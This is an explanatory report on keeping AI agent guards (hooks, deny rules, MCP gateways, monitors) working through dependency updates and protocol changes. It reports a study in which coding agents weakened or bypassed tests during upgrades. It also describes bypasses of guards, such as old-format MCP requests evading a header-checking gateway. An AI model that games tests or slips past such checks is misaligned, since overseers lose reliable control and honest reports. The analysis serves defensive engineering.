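Waiting periods need an exception for fixes like this one. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Its example of a manual exception sets the wait to zero and names one exact version. An exception that accepted the newest version would have let in the malware during the attack.

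When an operator freezes versions, someone has to read security notices. Bob's lockfile kept out the malware, but it also held LiteLLM at 1.80.0, which is older than the guardrail fix. It isn't clear whether that version had the flaw, because LiteLLM lists the duration of the leak as unknown. An operator who never updates a frozen set also misses LiteLLM's later security fixes.

### What pinning achieved in a simulation of npm

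He and colleagues tried to measure whether the benefits of pinning outweigh its drawbacks. They sampled 10,000 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and 10,000 other projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. For each project, they made a second version that pinned every direct dependency. They used an npm option to work out what npm would have installed for both versions on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They kept each project's own requirements unchanged, as if nobody had maintained it for a year.

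The averages below cover all five dates. A floating dependency has a version range that lets in new releases automatically, so malware could enter through it.

| Average per project | Original rules | Direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies, direct and transitive | 432.35 | 427.83 | −1% |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 | −18% |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
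| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |
| Packages installed in several versions at once | 22.38 | 23.51 | +5% |

Pinning removed almost none of the places where malware could enter, and it left projects with more known vulnerabilities. It stopped only about a fifth of the automatic updates, though this matters more for a safety layer that an ordinary update might break.

The benefit also depended on a project's size. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies (plus one) by

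−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of packages in the project's full set of dependencies. The median GitHub project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, for which the formula gives a reduction of about 9%. For a project with 2,000 dependencies it gives an increase of about 13%. The researchers put the break-even point at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects were larger than that.

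Pinning can backfire because npm installs multiple versions of a package when requirements conflict. Suppose an agent and its logging library both need the same parser. If both accept a range of versions, npm can usually install one copy that suits both. If the agent pins parser 1.2.0 while the logging library requires at least 1.3.0, npm installs two copies, each with its own dependencies, which may float. Most other package managers, including Python's, allow only one version of each package. For these, He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to have little effect on the number of floating dependencies but to make conflicts more work to resolve.

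The simulation probably inflates the figures for vulnerable and outdated packages under pinning. It pinned each dependency to the lowest version that the project accepted, whereas an operator who freezes a tested set would normally pin the newer version already in use. It also assumed that nobody updated a pin all year. The study counts automatic updates and opportunities for attack, but has no data on how many updates break anything, let alone a safety layer.

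Despite the study's title, the authors recommend freezing for applications. They advise developers to commit a lockfile that covers all dependencies, which 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. They object to pinning only direct dependencies while transitive ones can still change. They didn't simulate what happens when nobody updates the lockfile, but the number of known vulnerabilities would probably rise further, since transitive dependencies would stop receiving fixes too.

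A lockfile protects only the application that uses it. A library's developer can't pass one on through npm, so npm selects the transitive dependencies anew for everyone who installs the library. In a simulation by He and colleagues, 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and caught every malicious update. The average reach of an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages fell by 30% with ordinary pins, and by 76% when the 100 packages could also pin the transitive dependencies of everyone downstream. Without such a feature, an operator has to freeze the whole set of dependencies in the agent's own project.

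### How one package's requirements affect the rest

A failure in August 2026 shows how a working program can depend on a package missing from its list of requirements. Simon Willison maintains llm, a command-line tool for using language models. According to Security Arsenal's *Simon Willison's llm 0.32.1* (2026), the tool's code used httpx, a library for web requests, but didn't list it. The omission had done no harm because llm required OpenAI's Python library, which installed httpx for its own use.

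On August 11, a post in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI Python SDK 3.0.0* reported that OpenAI's library had switched from httpx to httpx2, a separate version. New installations of llm then lacked httpx and failed. On August 21, Willison released llm 0.32.1, which brought httpx back by requiring an OpenAI library below version 3. In *llm 0.33*, Willison (2026) calls this a "quick" fix. The next day's release adopted version 3 of OpenAI's library and moved llm to httpx2.

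Pinning llm to an exact version wouldn't have helped, because the change happened in one of its dependencies. A lockfile made before August 11 would have kept llm working. It would also have preserved a flaw, which Willison (2026) fixed in November, that could make llm send a user's OpenAI key to another company.

The breakage was obvious, so users noticed it and Willison repaired it. The forum post also mentions a less noticeable change in the same release of OpenAI's library. The library now checks whether servers are genuine using the security certificates installed in the operating system, instead of a list that came with a Python package. An operator who upgraded to fix a missing package could easily have missed that change.

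Willison's temporary fix shows that one package can prevent another from updating as well as allow it to. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, encountered this with the MCP SDK, the Python library that many frameworks use to communicate over the protocol. In September 2026, only OpenAI's integration, of the four in the study, accepted SDK version 2.1.1. Those from LangChain, Google and Microsoft required a version below 2. To test all four with the same SDK, Patodiya used version 1.29.1, whose latest supported protocol was the November 2025 revision.

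If an operator installs OpenAI's framework and Google's in one Python environment, Google's requirement keeps both on the old version of the SDK, because the environment can hold only one copy. That protects a gateway written for the old message format from one source of change, though not from updates to tool servers that other people host. But if a security fix for the SDK came out only in version 2, the operator couldn't install it until Google relaxed its requirement. The operator could run the two frameworks in separate environments, but would then have to maintain two lockfiles and test two sets of components.

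## The case for updating often and testing each update

Engineers who favor frequent updates point out that an operator who stays on a version with a faulty guard keeps the fault, because the fix comes in a later release. They also argue that the operator will have to upgrade eventually, and that thirty small upgrades are easier to check than one upgrade that combines the changes from thirty releases.

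### A week of repairs in April 2026

Claude Code's deny rules let an operator forbid particular shell commands. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a security fix in version 2.1.113, dated April 17, that made these rules also match commands run through common wrapper programs (programs that start other programs). An operator who had frozen Claude Code at 2.1.112 the day before would have kept the narrower matching, even though the rules in the settings file would have looked complete. The gap would also have become riskier on April 17, because anyone could then read about it.

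Updates that week repaired other faults in safety layers too. Before April 10, one unrecognized hook name in a settings file made Claude Code ignore the whole file. Before April 15, if a hook rewrote a command while approving it, Claude Code might not check the new command against the deny rules. The April 17 release also fixed a fault that let some commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt. A version frozen in early April was therefore a poor choice for anyone relying on these controls, even if it had done well in tests.

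The same release shows why some operators hesitate to update. In 2.1.113, Anthropic also replaced the command-line tool's core JavaScript program with a native one, built separately for each operating system. Operators couldn't get the deny-rule fix without this much larger change. A monitor that found the agent by looking for a JavaScript process, for instance, might have stopped finding it.

### Technical lag

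Researchers call the distance between an installed version and the newest one technical lag. *MALTA* (2026) defines it generally as a comparison between a system's current state and a "gold standard", with a function that computes the gap. The gold standard might be the newest release or the newest one without known vulnerabilities, so the same installation can have several lags. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt*, reviewed 18 studies and found that most measured lag by time or number of versions.

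*Software Ecosystem Dependency Management* (Mens, 2026) uses the example of express, a popular JavaScript library for web servers. The table shows how far version 4.18.2, from October 2022, had fallen behind by December 1, 2025. The periods in months are calculated from the release dates Mens gives.

| Measure | Lag of express 4.18.2 |
|---|---|
| Versions behind | 1 patch, 4 minor and 1 major |
| Time between its release and that of the newest version 4 | Almost 38 months |
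| Time since a newer patch became available | 21 months |
| Known vulnerabilities that an upgrade would fix | 2 |

This kind of lag is common. According to Panter and Eisty, the typical lag in npm is seven to nine months, and rigid version requirements are a significant cause. They also cite a finding that nearly 70% of popular container images built on another image inherit an outdated one. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) reports that 71.6% of 142,355 direct dependencies in Maven, the main registry for Java, were out of date.

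Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, called a pin stale if a newer release with the same major version was already available when the project itself came out. More than 60% of projects that used Maven's 500 most popular libraries had stale pins. Upgrading would have removed known vulnerabilities in 10% of cases and introduced them in 3%. The study used a May 2023 snapshot so that people had time to discover flaws in the newer versions too.

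These figures support updating, but they describe ordinary packages and known vulnerabilities. An operator still running Claude Code 2.1.112 on April 17 was one patch version and one day behind, almost no lag by the usual measures, but had a deny rule with a published gap. None of the measures in the review counts missing fixes to guards. Panter and Eisty also point out that developers have no measure of when a new release has become safe to adopt.

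### Small upgrades and large ones

If an operator skips 30 releases, upgrades, and finds that a hook no longer blocks anything, any of the 30 could be responsible. The operator can test the middle release, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about five rounds. The search is harder if two changes in different releases caused the failure together. An operator who had tested every release would have known at once which one triggered the failure and would have had only one set of release notes to read.

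Delaying an upgrade can also make it larger. Panter and Eisty compare this to interest on a debt, since a late upgrade often means rewriting more code and retesting more of the system, but they don't measure the extra work. The harm from missing an urgent fix is easier to see. Vikram and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in which attackers took data on over 140 million people after the company had left an available patch uninstalled for more than two months.

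But an operator who updates constantly also gets changes that the vendor soon reverses. Anthropic's April changelog lists a limit on retries that it introduced one day and removed the next, and a fault with some MCP servers that lasted two days. That autumn, the switch to auto mode for certain non-interactive sessions lasted 17 days, so an operator who updated monthly might never have run it. An operator who installed every release within minutes would also have been among the first to run the malicious LiteLLM packages. The sensible way to update often is probably to do so every week or two, and sooner for a named security fix.

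### The stages of an upgrade

A careful upgrade starts when an update bot such as Dependabot or Renovate opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that people and programs can check before accepting it. This removes one common reason for falling behind. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) cites research in which 81.5% of 4,600 Java projects kept outdated dependencies because of a lack of awareness and the extra work involved. Automation can work at a large scale, at least for simple changes. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024 came from an automated system that includes a dependency updater.

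Automated tests then run on the proposed version. If they pass, the operator starts a shadow deployment, in which both versions receive the same inputs but only the old one acts. If both acted, they could duplicate actions such as sending an email. To check a safety layer, the operator can also pass each tool call that the old version proposes to the new version's guards and record their decisions without acting on them. The operator then needs to explain any call that the old guards block but the new ones allow.

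The operator next runs a canary release, giving the new version a small share of the real work, perhaps 5%, to limit the damage from any fault. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the old version using the lockfile and container image from before the upgrade.

Rolling back an update doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or restore a file it has deleted. The old version may also be unable to read files written under the new one. For example, anyone who adopted Claude Code's shorter attribution setting in September and then rolled back to an older version would have lost every hook in the same settings file.

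Shadow and canary runs are also unlikely to reveal the loss of a guard that rarely acts. In the earlier example of a monitor that raises one alert every ten weeks on average, a week of shadow running has about a 10% chance of including an action that should trigger it, and a week of canary running on 5% of the work has about a 0.5% chance. The operator can fix this by running a known-bad test instead of waiting for a real forbidden action.

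### A staged upgrade on a simulated robot arm

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline like this on an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. The agent's skills of grasping, aligning and placing objects were separate modules with version numbers. For each skill, the researchers prepared six good upgrades and eight with planted faults, such as a request for wider permissions or weakened error recovery.

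Researchers compared an agent that never upgraded, one that installed each new version immediately, and one that used a seven-stage pipeline. The pipeline registered a new version, checked its compatibility, tested it in isolation, ran it in shadow mode, activated it conditionally, monitored it, and rolled it back if necessary. The compatibility checks also covered recovery, including whether the monitor could still detect known signs of failure.

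| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety results were strong within the simulation. The initial screening stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades, leaving six for later stages. Of the regressions that the isolated tests or the shadow run detected, 40% appeared only in the shadow run, which supports using both. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts.

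In Qin and colleagues' experiments, immediate upgrades raised task completion by an average of 7.4 percentage points over no upgrades, while staged upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages cast doubt on their conclusion that staged upgrades preserve most of the benefit of upgrading, but the results varied a lot between runs, so the true share could be higher or lower. In a further experiment with three sets of admission rules, the pipeline caught every faulty upgrade but appears to have rejected more than half of the good ones. Qin and colleagues call this figure a false accept rate even though they describe rejections, and they give different numbers of runs and rounds in different parts of the paper.

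For safety layers, a bigger limitation is that the upgrades changed the robot's skills but not the software enforcing the rules. The study shows that a working safety layer can help screen upgrades to an agent, but it doesn't test what happens when an upgrade breaks the safety layer.

### How many bad updates ordinary tests catch

A staged upgrade depends on somebody or something noticing faults. Hejderup and Gousios (2021), in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, measured how well Java projects' own tests do this. In 521 well-tested projects, the tests exercised 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to transitive ones. They then created 1,122,420 artificial updates for 262 projects, each with a simple fault in code the project used, and ran the projects' tests.

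Hejderup reports in *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?*, a summary of a talk on the study, that the average test suite caught 47% of faulty updates to direct dependencies and 35% of those to transitive ones. An update bot that accepted every update that passed would have let in about half of the faulty direct updates and two thirds of the faulty transitive ones. The faults were artificial, and real changes may be easier or harder to spot, but the projects had good tests by ordinary standards.

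One remedy is to borrow tests from other projects that use the same library. Vikram and colleagues built a prototype that runs these tests, and found that one to five extra test suites covered 35% to 100% more of the library's code. Operators who use the same agent framework could pool their tests similarly.

Another remedy is to have a language model write the missing tests. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) tried this in *BreakGuard* on 89 real updates that had broken Java projects. A model wrote tests for every project method that called the updated library, without being told what had changed. The researchers counted an update as detected if at least one test passed with the old version and failed with the new one.

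The best of nine combinations of model and prompt detected 27 of the 89 updates (30.3%), at an average cost of about $0.90. Most of the difficulty was in getting tests to run. That combination produced valid tests for only 31 updates, and detected 27 of those. The models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026 standards and had one attempt at each test, with no chance to fix errors. A current coding agent would very likely do better.

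Across all combinations, 3,566 tests detected a breaking update, but 95.1% of them did so by crashing because a class or method had disappeared. Only 25 tests (0.7%) caught a wrong value. A better model would write more tests that run, but those tests would still need the correct value to catch a wrong one.

One of the missed updates closely resembles the loss of a safety layer. Java programs use the SLF4J library to write logs. After an upgrade from version 1.7.36 to 2.0.2, SLF4J no longer recognized one project's logging component and switched to a substitute that discards every message, which would have left a log reader with nothing to read. The generated test wrote a log message and passed because no error occurred. It would have caught the fault only if it had checked the log for the message.

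Raj and colleagues needed to know which updates were breaking, so they chose ones that had already failed the projects' existing tests. Their sample therefore leaves out breakage that those tests missed, which is the kind that matters most here. It also contains no harmless updates, so the study doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

### Coding agents and hidden breakage

An update bot changes a version number, but the code that uses the new version may also need to change. Operators increasingly give this work to coding agents. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do it on 203 upgrades from real projects in five package ecosystems. They kept an upgrade only if it made the project fail a set of tests and the human developers' repair made those tests pass. The agents received the project as it was before the upgrade and an instruction to upgrade,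 but not the developers' repair or the final tests.

The best of ten set-ups, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with the model GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%), and all ten failed the same 65. The best set-up ran tests or builds in 169 of its attempts, so neglected testing doesn't explain these results. The most common fault, in 36.5% of failed attempts across all set-ups, was updating only some of the affected code. In another 5.6%, the agent weakened or bypassed tests. An operator who lets an agent carry out upgrades should therefore keep safety-layer tests where that agent can't edit them.

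Some of the failures are debatable. In one upgrade, a database query library began raising an error when a sum exceeded the largest allowed integer. Two agents added code to keep the old behavior, which counted as a failure because the project's maintainers had accepted the new behavior. An operator whose guard relied on the old behavior might have preferred the agents' solution.

The overall score also reflects a hard sample, since Luo and colleagues left out every upgrade a bot could finish alone. Each set-up had one attempt of up to an hour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Giving the agent short instructions to read the migration guide, search for every affected place and test again at the end raised the best result to 56.7%.

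Good information about the change seems to help even more. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repaired 89.5% of 95 upgrades with the same model by first condensing the library's release notes into a short list of migration rules. Giving coding agents the raw notes instead lowered their success by up to 23 percentage points. The 95 upgrades involved ten popular libraries with well-documented changes, so the method may do worse on agent frameworks. It can't extract migration rules from a changelog entry that reads "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

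In both studies, an upgrade counted as finished when the tests passed, but real upgrades can pass tests and still fail in production. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated dependency upgrade that passed the company's safety checks, then failed in production and affected users.

### Testing the guard itself

The studies above concern software that performs tasks, where a fault usually affects the result sooner or later. A missing guard doesn't affect the results of permitted work, so tests of that work can cover every line of an agent's ordinary code and still pass when the guard is gone.

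Take a hook that lets an agent delete files in a folder called `scratch` and nowhere else. An operator could write these two tests, in which `call_tool` sends a tool call through the real agent framework:

```python
def test_permitted_deletion():
    call_tool("delete_file", "scratch/old.txt")
    assert not exists("scratch/old.txt")

def test_forbidden_deletion():
    call_tool("delete_file", "protected/decoy.txt")
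    assert exists("protected/decoy.txt")
```

Both files exist before the tests start, and the decoy contains nothing of value.

| State of the software | Permitted deletion | Forbidden deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Passes | Passes |
| An update has disconnected the hook | Passes | **Fails** |
| An update has broken the deletion tool | **Fails** | Passes |

Most projects have many tests like the first but few like the second. The operator needs both, because if the deletion tool is broken, the decoy survives whether or not the hook works. The second test is therefore informative only when the first also passes.

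The second test should send the tool call directly instead of asking the model to delete the decoy, because if the model declines, the file stays in place and the test passes without reaching the hook. The call should also go through the framework, because a script that works when run by hand can still fail as a hook, as it did for the Cursor user whose hook failed on an invisible character. Each route to the same action should have its own version of the test. LiteLLM's guardrails, for example, needed separate tests for streamed and whole replies.

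An operator can check whether the tests are good enough by planting a fault, as Hejderup and Gousios did. Before upgrading, the operator disconnects each guard in a test environment and runs all the tests. If the tests still pass, they would also pass after an update that disconnected the guard.

Tests like these take seconds, so operators can run them automatically on every release, even if a product has several a day. That answers much of the objection that frequent updates demand constant retesting. But an update can also add a new way to take a forbidden action, which existing tests won't cover. When Anthropic introduced mods that could run tools themselves, no existing test would have tried a forbidden action through a mod, and someone had to read the release notes to know they needed to add one.

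## The case for stable, versioned interfaces

Engineers who favor stable interfaces want vendors to promise that event names, message formats, matching rules and log fields will keep working until an announced date. They think vendors are better placed than operators to catch breaking changes. When a vendor changes how a hook matches tool names, a developer at the company knows about it that day, while thousands of operators have to discover it for themselves. Operators can test only for behavior they know they depend on, and even those who test every update find a broken guard only after the change has shipped.

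Semantic Versioning doesn't supply this promise by itself, because it covers only what a vendor has declared public.

### What a vendor would promise

Suppose Claude Code's hyphen change had gone through such a process. The operator's settings might have looked like this, in a format made up for the example:

```json
{
  "hookInterface": 2,
  "event": "PreToolUse",
  "matcher": "mcp__brave-search",
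  "required": true
}
```

Under interface 2, a matcher can match part of a tool's name. The vendor releases interface 3, which requires the matcher to match the whole name. For an announced period, perhaps a year, the software keeps applying the old rule to any file marked 2 and warns the operator at startup that the rule will change. After that, it will not start with the old file, because the operator marked the hook as required. An operator who changes the 2 to a 3 but forgets to update the matcher gets a warning that the rule matches none of the connected tools.

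That warning would sometimes be a false alarm, for instance when the search server is offline. It would also miss a rule that has lost only part of its coverage, such as `Edit(src/**)` after Claude Code narrowed it. Comparing the tools and folders each rule covers before and after an update would catch more.

The vendor would also put changes to permissions, hooks and logging under their own heading in the release notes. An update bot could look for that heading and hold the update until a person had read the section. The hyphen change in Claude Code's June 26 entry, which appeared in a collapsed list of fixes, would have been harder to miss.

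The refusal to start has to be built in before anyone needs it, because an older version that doesn't recognize `required` would probably ignore it. MCP avoids a similar problem by including a version in every request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a server that doesn't support that version must return an error listing the versions it supports.

### MCP's five revisions

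MCP's maintainers change the protocol's version date only when they make an incompatible change, according to Model Context Protocol. A new date therefore means that something may break, but it doesn't show what. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the latest revision as the fifth.

| Revision | Examples of what changed |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | First release |
| 2025-03-26 | Added batching, which put several messages in one request; deprecated an older way of connecting over the web |
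| 2025-06-18 | Removed batching |
| 2025-11-25 | Added a notice that a user had finished a step outside the client |
| 2026-07-28 | Removed that notice, the opening handshake and sessions |

Batching let a single request carry a list of messages, so a gateway that expected one message per request needed new code to read lists. Batching was removed twelve weeks after it was introduced, and gateways no longer needed that code.

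The 2026 revision is a much larger change. The old handshake began with an `initialize` request, in which the client gave its name, protocol version and capabilities (the optional features it supports). Now every request must include the protocol version and capabilities, and should include the client's name.

The maintainers had a good reason for this. If a service ran on ten machines, it had to send each client back to the machine that held its session, or share session data among them. In the announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) says any machine can now answer any request, but acknowledges "some migration cost", especially for developers who relied on session IDs.

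### What a checker built on the handshake would lose

Take a server that deletes customer records and requires a person's approval when the request comes from an unattended agent called `night-batch`. In TypeScript, the check might look like this:

```typescript
const client = server.getClientVersion();
if (client?.name === "night-batch") {
  requireApproval();
}
```

The function `getClientVersion()` normally returns the name that the client gave in the handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol migration guide, it returns `undefined` when a local client connects with the new protocol. A server that requires approval only for certain named clients would then delete records without asking anyone, because the missing name wouldn't match. If the developer had instead required approval for every client except one trusted app, the missing name would have caused unnecessary approval requests.

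Updating the library causes this failure only if the developer also replaces one line of code to let the server accept the new protocol. The server still accepts old clients after that change, and the check still works for them, so a test with an old client would pass.

The guide documents the `undefined` value but reports no case of a guard failing because of it, so the failure described here is an inference. The guide also tells developers not to base security decisions on a client's name, because clients report it themselves. A hostile client could always have evaded the old rule by lying about its name, but the rule would have stopped an honest batch agent from deleting records by mistake.

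Other checks could fail in similar ways. The left and middle columns below follow Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and the right column is inference.

| What a checker used before | What replaces it | What an unchanged checker would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A session ID shared by related calls | An identifier that the server creates and the client passes as a tool argument | Treat each call as unrelated to the others |
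| Capabilities that the client sent once | Capabilities in every request | Find no capabilities on record |
| A separate request in which a server asks the user a question | A question inside the tool call's result | Miss the question |
| One request for a call that needs the user's answer | A first request, then a repeat with the answer attached | Count one call as two |

Double counting would make a limit on deletions take effect too early, which is annoying but safe. Missing the server's question would be more serious, for example if the checker looks for servers that ask users for passwords.

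Nwodo and Garg (2026) argue in *Governance as Infrastructure* that many designs let a session carry the caller's identity and permissions, so a gateway could check them once and trust the calls that followed. Without sessions, they argue, the gateway has to establish both for every call. Their example is an invented company with about 50 server connections, so the paper supports the reasoning but doesn't document a real failure.

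### When old and new formats overlap

A server may accept both the old and new formats at the same address, which keeps older clients and checkers working. Only a client and server with no format in common are incompatible, and even then there may be no error. According to the Model Context Protocol, an old server may carry out a new client's request under the old rules if the method exists in both versions.

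Accepting both the old and new formats can also let requests bypass a new checker. Suppose a gateway's only rule is to refuse requests whose new `Mcp-Name` header, which names the tool, is `delete_file`. If the server behind it accepts both formats, an old-format request without that header can still call `delete_file`.

| Request to delete a file | `Mcp-Name` header | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New format | `delete_file` | The gateway refuses it |
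| New format with a false header | `read_file` | The gateway forwards it, and the server rejects it because the header and body disagree |
| Old format | None | The gateway forwards it, and the server deletes the file |

In the proposal that introduced these headers, Model Context Protocol already advises gateways to check the protocol version as well, and to reject requests whose version is older or missing. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example of such a rule and suggests sending older requests to a gateway that reads the body instead. This is more practical than rejecting them when agents call other people's servers, since *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72.9% of remote endpoints with an identifiable format showed only the old handshake in November 2026.

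A client can also switch formats without anyone editing it. The TypeScript client keeps using the old format by default, but the Ruby client, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*, checks which format each server supports and uses the new one if it can. A Ruby client's traffic could therefore switch formats when someone else upgrades the server, and a gateway that counts calls by session ID would stop finding any IDs.

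Clients can also remember which format a server used. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* warns that a client that has stored "new" for a server gets an error if that becomes wrong, while a client that has stored "old" keeps working without an error after the server upgrades. That client would keep sending requests without an `Mcp-Name` header, and they would keep getting past the gateway in the example.

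Nwodo and Garg recommend treating a header mismatch as a security event, but even the error code for it has changed. The maintainers moved it from -32001 to -32020, and Körbächer found the old number still in the documentation for the C# library. An operator who built an alert from that page would be monitoring for a code that up-to-date servers don't send.

### Twelve months' notice

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no formal policy for removing features until its maintainers adopted one with the July 2026 revision. The policy requires a deprecated feature to stay in the protocol for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if the feature can't be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. If the deprecation plan names a replacement, that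 replacement must already be available when the deprecation takes effect.

The official top-tier libraries must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers whose programs use them. A library that persistently fails to do this can lose its top-tier status.

The biggest changes in July didn't get this treatment. Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, points out that the maintainers deleted sessions and the handshake instead of deprecating them first. The specification sets no retirement date for the older revision, so developers could keep running it and nothing had to stop working on July 28. But developers who moved to the new revision didn't get a year in which it supported both designs.

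A promise to keep a feature for a set period should also cover its defaults. MCP's deprecated logging feature should keep working until at least July 2027, but in the July revision the maintainers also changed how a client asks for logs. A server may now send log messages for a request only if that request names a log level, and the TypeScript client doesn't add one by default. A log reader that depended on those messages would receive nothing after the switch, even though the feature is still within its twelve-month deprecation period.

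The policy's proposal also lists two gaps. If a library supports only the newest revision, a developer who rarely updates can jump from a version released before the deprecation to one released after the removal without seeing a warning. An operator who has frozen the library for eighteen months is in this position. The protocol also has no way to announce a deprecation inside its messages, so a developer who uses no official library has to read the changelog.

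A deprecation notice may not persuade many people to switch. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao et al., 2025) found that 194 of 341 MCP clients used an older web connection. The maintainers had deprecated that connection in March 2025, in a notice that gave no removal date.

MCP's policy covers the protocol, but not the libraries and frameworks built on it. The PHP library has adopted the same twelve-month period for its own functions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*. A framework can still change a valid message before a guard sees it. Patodiya sent 18 prepared tool results through four frameworks on the same protocol revision and found 13 cases in which information that a program might need was changed or missing in the output. For instance, some frameworks turned structured data into plain text, so a guard that reads the structured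 field would find it empty. Google's framework passed every main test. The cases were constructed, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice, but they suggest that a guard inside a framework also needs a promise of stability from the framework's developers.

### How Kubernetes keeps a check attached

Kubernetes, the system for running containers, had the same problem of one action arriving under two versions of an interface. Kubernetes can send a change to an outside service, called an admission webhook, for approval before carrying it out. The operator writes rules for which requests go to that service.

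Suppose a webhook rejects any Deployment (a description of a program to run) that would give the program full administrator rights. The operator registers it like this:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  apiVersions: ["v1"]
  operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
matchPolicy: Exact
```

Kubernetes used to accept the same Deployment under two API versions, `apps/v1` and the older `extensions/v1beta1`. Its documentation on dynamic admission control explains how the `matchPolicy` setting handles requests made under either one.

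| Version named in the request | `Exact` | `Equivalent` |
|---|---|---|
| `apps/v1` | The webhook checks it | The webhook checks it |
| `extensions/v1beta1` | The request skips the webhook, and the program runs | Kubernetes converts it to `apps/v1`, and the webhook checks it |

Under `Exact`, a user could run the forbidden program by changing one line at the top of the file. The webhook would never receive the request, even though it was healthy and correctly configured. The developers changed the default from `Exact` in the beta version of webhook settings to `Equivalent` in the stable version. The documentation recommends `Equivalent` because it keeps webhooks working when an upgrade adds a new version of an interface.

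The protection depends on Kubernetes still serving the version that the webhook is registered for. After Kubernetes 1.16 dropped `extensions/v1beta1`, a webhook registered only for that version no longer received Deployments created under `apps/v1`. The documentation therefore advises operators to register for stable versions.

An agent framework could do something similar by translating each new event into the form that an older hook expects. This works when both versions contain the same information. A translator could copy a client's name from a new MCP request into the field that an old checker reads, but it couldn't recover which calls belonged to one session if nothing in the requests links them. In that case, sending an error would be better than sending the checker a blank field.

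### New names for AI traces

Deprecating MCP's logging feature creates a further problem, because OpenTelemetry, one of the replacements the maintainers suggest, was still changing its field names for AI systems in 2025. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and it includes agreed names for the fields in a record. Version 1.37 of its conventions renamed the field that identifies the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that looked for `gen_ai.system` would find nothing in records that used only the new name.

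OpenTelemetry's developers tried to prevent this by making the new names optional. They said existing recording libraries should keep sending the old names unless an operator sets the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. The alert therefore keeps working until someone sets the variable, and that person can update the alert at the same time.

For ordinary web traffic, the developers also let operators set the same variable to `http/dup`, which makes a library send each changed field under both its old and new names. An operator can then build the new alert and confirm that it fires on the same events as the old one before turning off the old names. The AI setting lacked this option in 2025 and switched directly from the old names to the new ones.

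The guidance covered libraries that already used the older conventions. A library written later could use the new names from the start, so an operator with both kinds might still have to search for the old and new names.

### Who pays for stability

Keeping an interface stable takes work, as does adapting to a changed one, and software communities divide that work differently. Bogart, Kästner and colleagues interviewed developers in three communities for *How to Break an API* (2016). Developers of Eclipse, a programming environment, mostly did the work themselves by keeping old interfaces working for years. At CRAN, the archive for the statistical language R, developers who changed a package were expected to warn those who depended on it, who then had to adapt quickly. On npm, developers were freer to break an interface if they raised the major version number, and users adapted their code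 when they chose to upgrade.

Agent vendors mostly follow something like npm's approach, but npm users can usually decide when to accept a new major version. Users of an agent that updates itself have to do the same work to adapt but can't choose when, which matters for safety layers.

Critics of early stability promises worry that they lock in bad designs. MCP's sessions are a decent example. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, describes a sample shopping program whose `checkout` tool takes no arguments because the server finds the cart through the session. Anyone reading the log has to work out from earlier calls what the agent bought. If the maintainers had promised in 2025 to keep sessions for five years, they would have kept a design that makes agents harder to audit. Some vendors also find old versions expensive to maintain. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026,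 large companies that use MCP called supporting old versions indefinitely "corrosive tech debt".

Vendors also have a commercial reason to move quickly. A new way for agents to use tools can win customers, but few people choose a coding agent for its stable log field names.

Supporters of stable interfaces can accept much of this, because they are asking for notice and a period of overlap, not for permanent designs. A vendor can also label a new interface experimental and make no promises about its stability yet. Kubernetes does this with separate rules for alpha, beta and stable features, and MCP's policy proposal suggests that a similar label would have let the maintainers drop batching without waiting a year. Operators would then know not to rely on an experimental hook as their only guard.

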